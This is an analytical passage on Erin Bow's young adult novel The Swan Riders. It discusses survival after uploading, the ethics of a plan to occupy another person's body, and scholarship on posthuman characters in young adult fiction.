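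On the standard biological view, as Weber describes it, a person can survive without their original brain if the organism lives on. Greta's organism comes out of the grey room alive, so a biological theorist could reach the odd conclusion that she survived the upload but will die when she leaves her body for a Rider's. A psychological theorist would say that she survives that move.

Talis's plan would be worse for the Rider. Rachel's oath allows Talis to use her body, but she can't live her own life while he does. Greta spent her childhood as security for her mother's promises, and the plan would in turn use someone else so that Greta could live.

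### Posthuman characters in young adult fiction

Scholars of young adult fiction use the word "posthuman" for characters in whom technology has replaced or enhanced something human. *Posthumanism in Young Adult Fiction* (Tarr and White, 2018), a collection of essays on novels such as Nancy Farmer's *The House of the Scorpion*, connects such characters with the "in-betweenness" of adolescence and with teenagers' worries about their bodies. Greta can be read this way, with her silver fingertips and a body that no longer suits her, but unlike most teenagers, she can't expect to grow into her body.

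Flanagan's *Technology and identity in young adult fiction*, published two years before *The Swan Riders*, examines fragmented identities, agency shared among several beings, and the body's role in forming a self. According to the British Society for Literature and Science's 2016 review, Flanagan notes that since 2000 more books for young readers have shown technology helping young people, for example through supportive communities. Bow is less cheerful, since the community of AIs that Greta joins has hardly any members left. But the review also mentions the right to autonomy and self-definition, and Greta asserts something like it when she objects to the cuts in her memory.

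In the novels Shakeshaft studied for the Cambridge doctoral thesis *Finding the 'human' in the 'posthuman'*, human qualities stay more important than technology, however superior the technology looks. Greta's story fits that pattern because Elián cares less about her new powers than about her loss of concern for other people.

In *The Cyborgian Fairytale*, Brown (2025) finds that the cyborg heroine of Marissa Meyer's *Cinder* can unsettle the boundary between human and machine while still repeating the old roles of prince and damsel in distress. Greta mostly escapes those roles because she rescues Elián and loves another princess.
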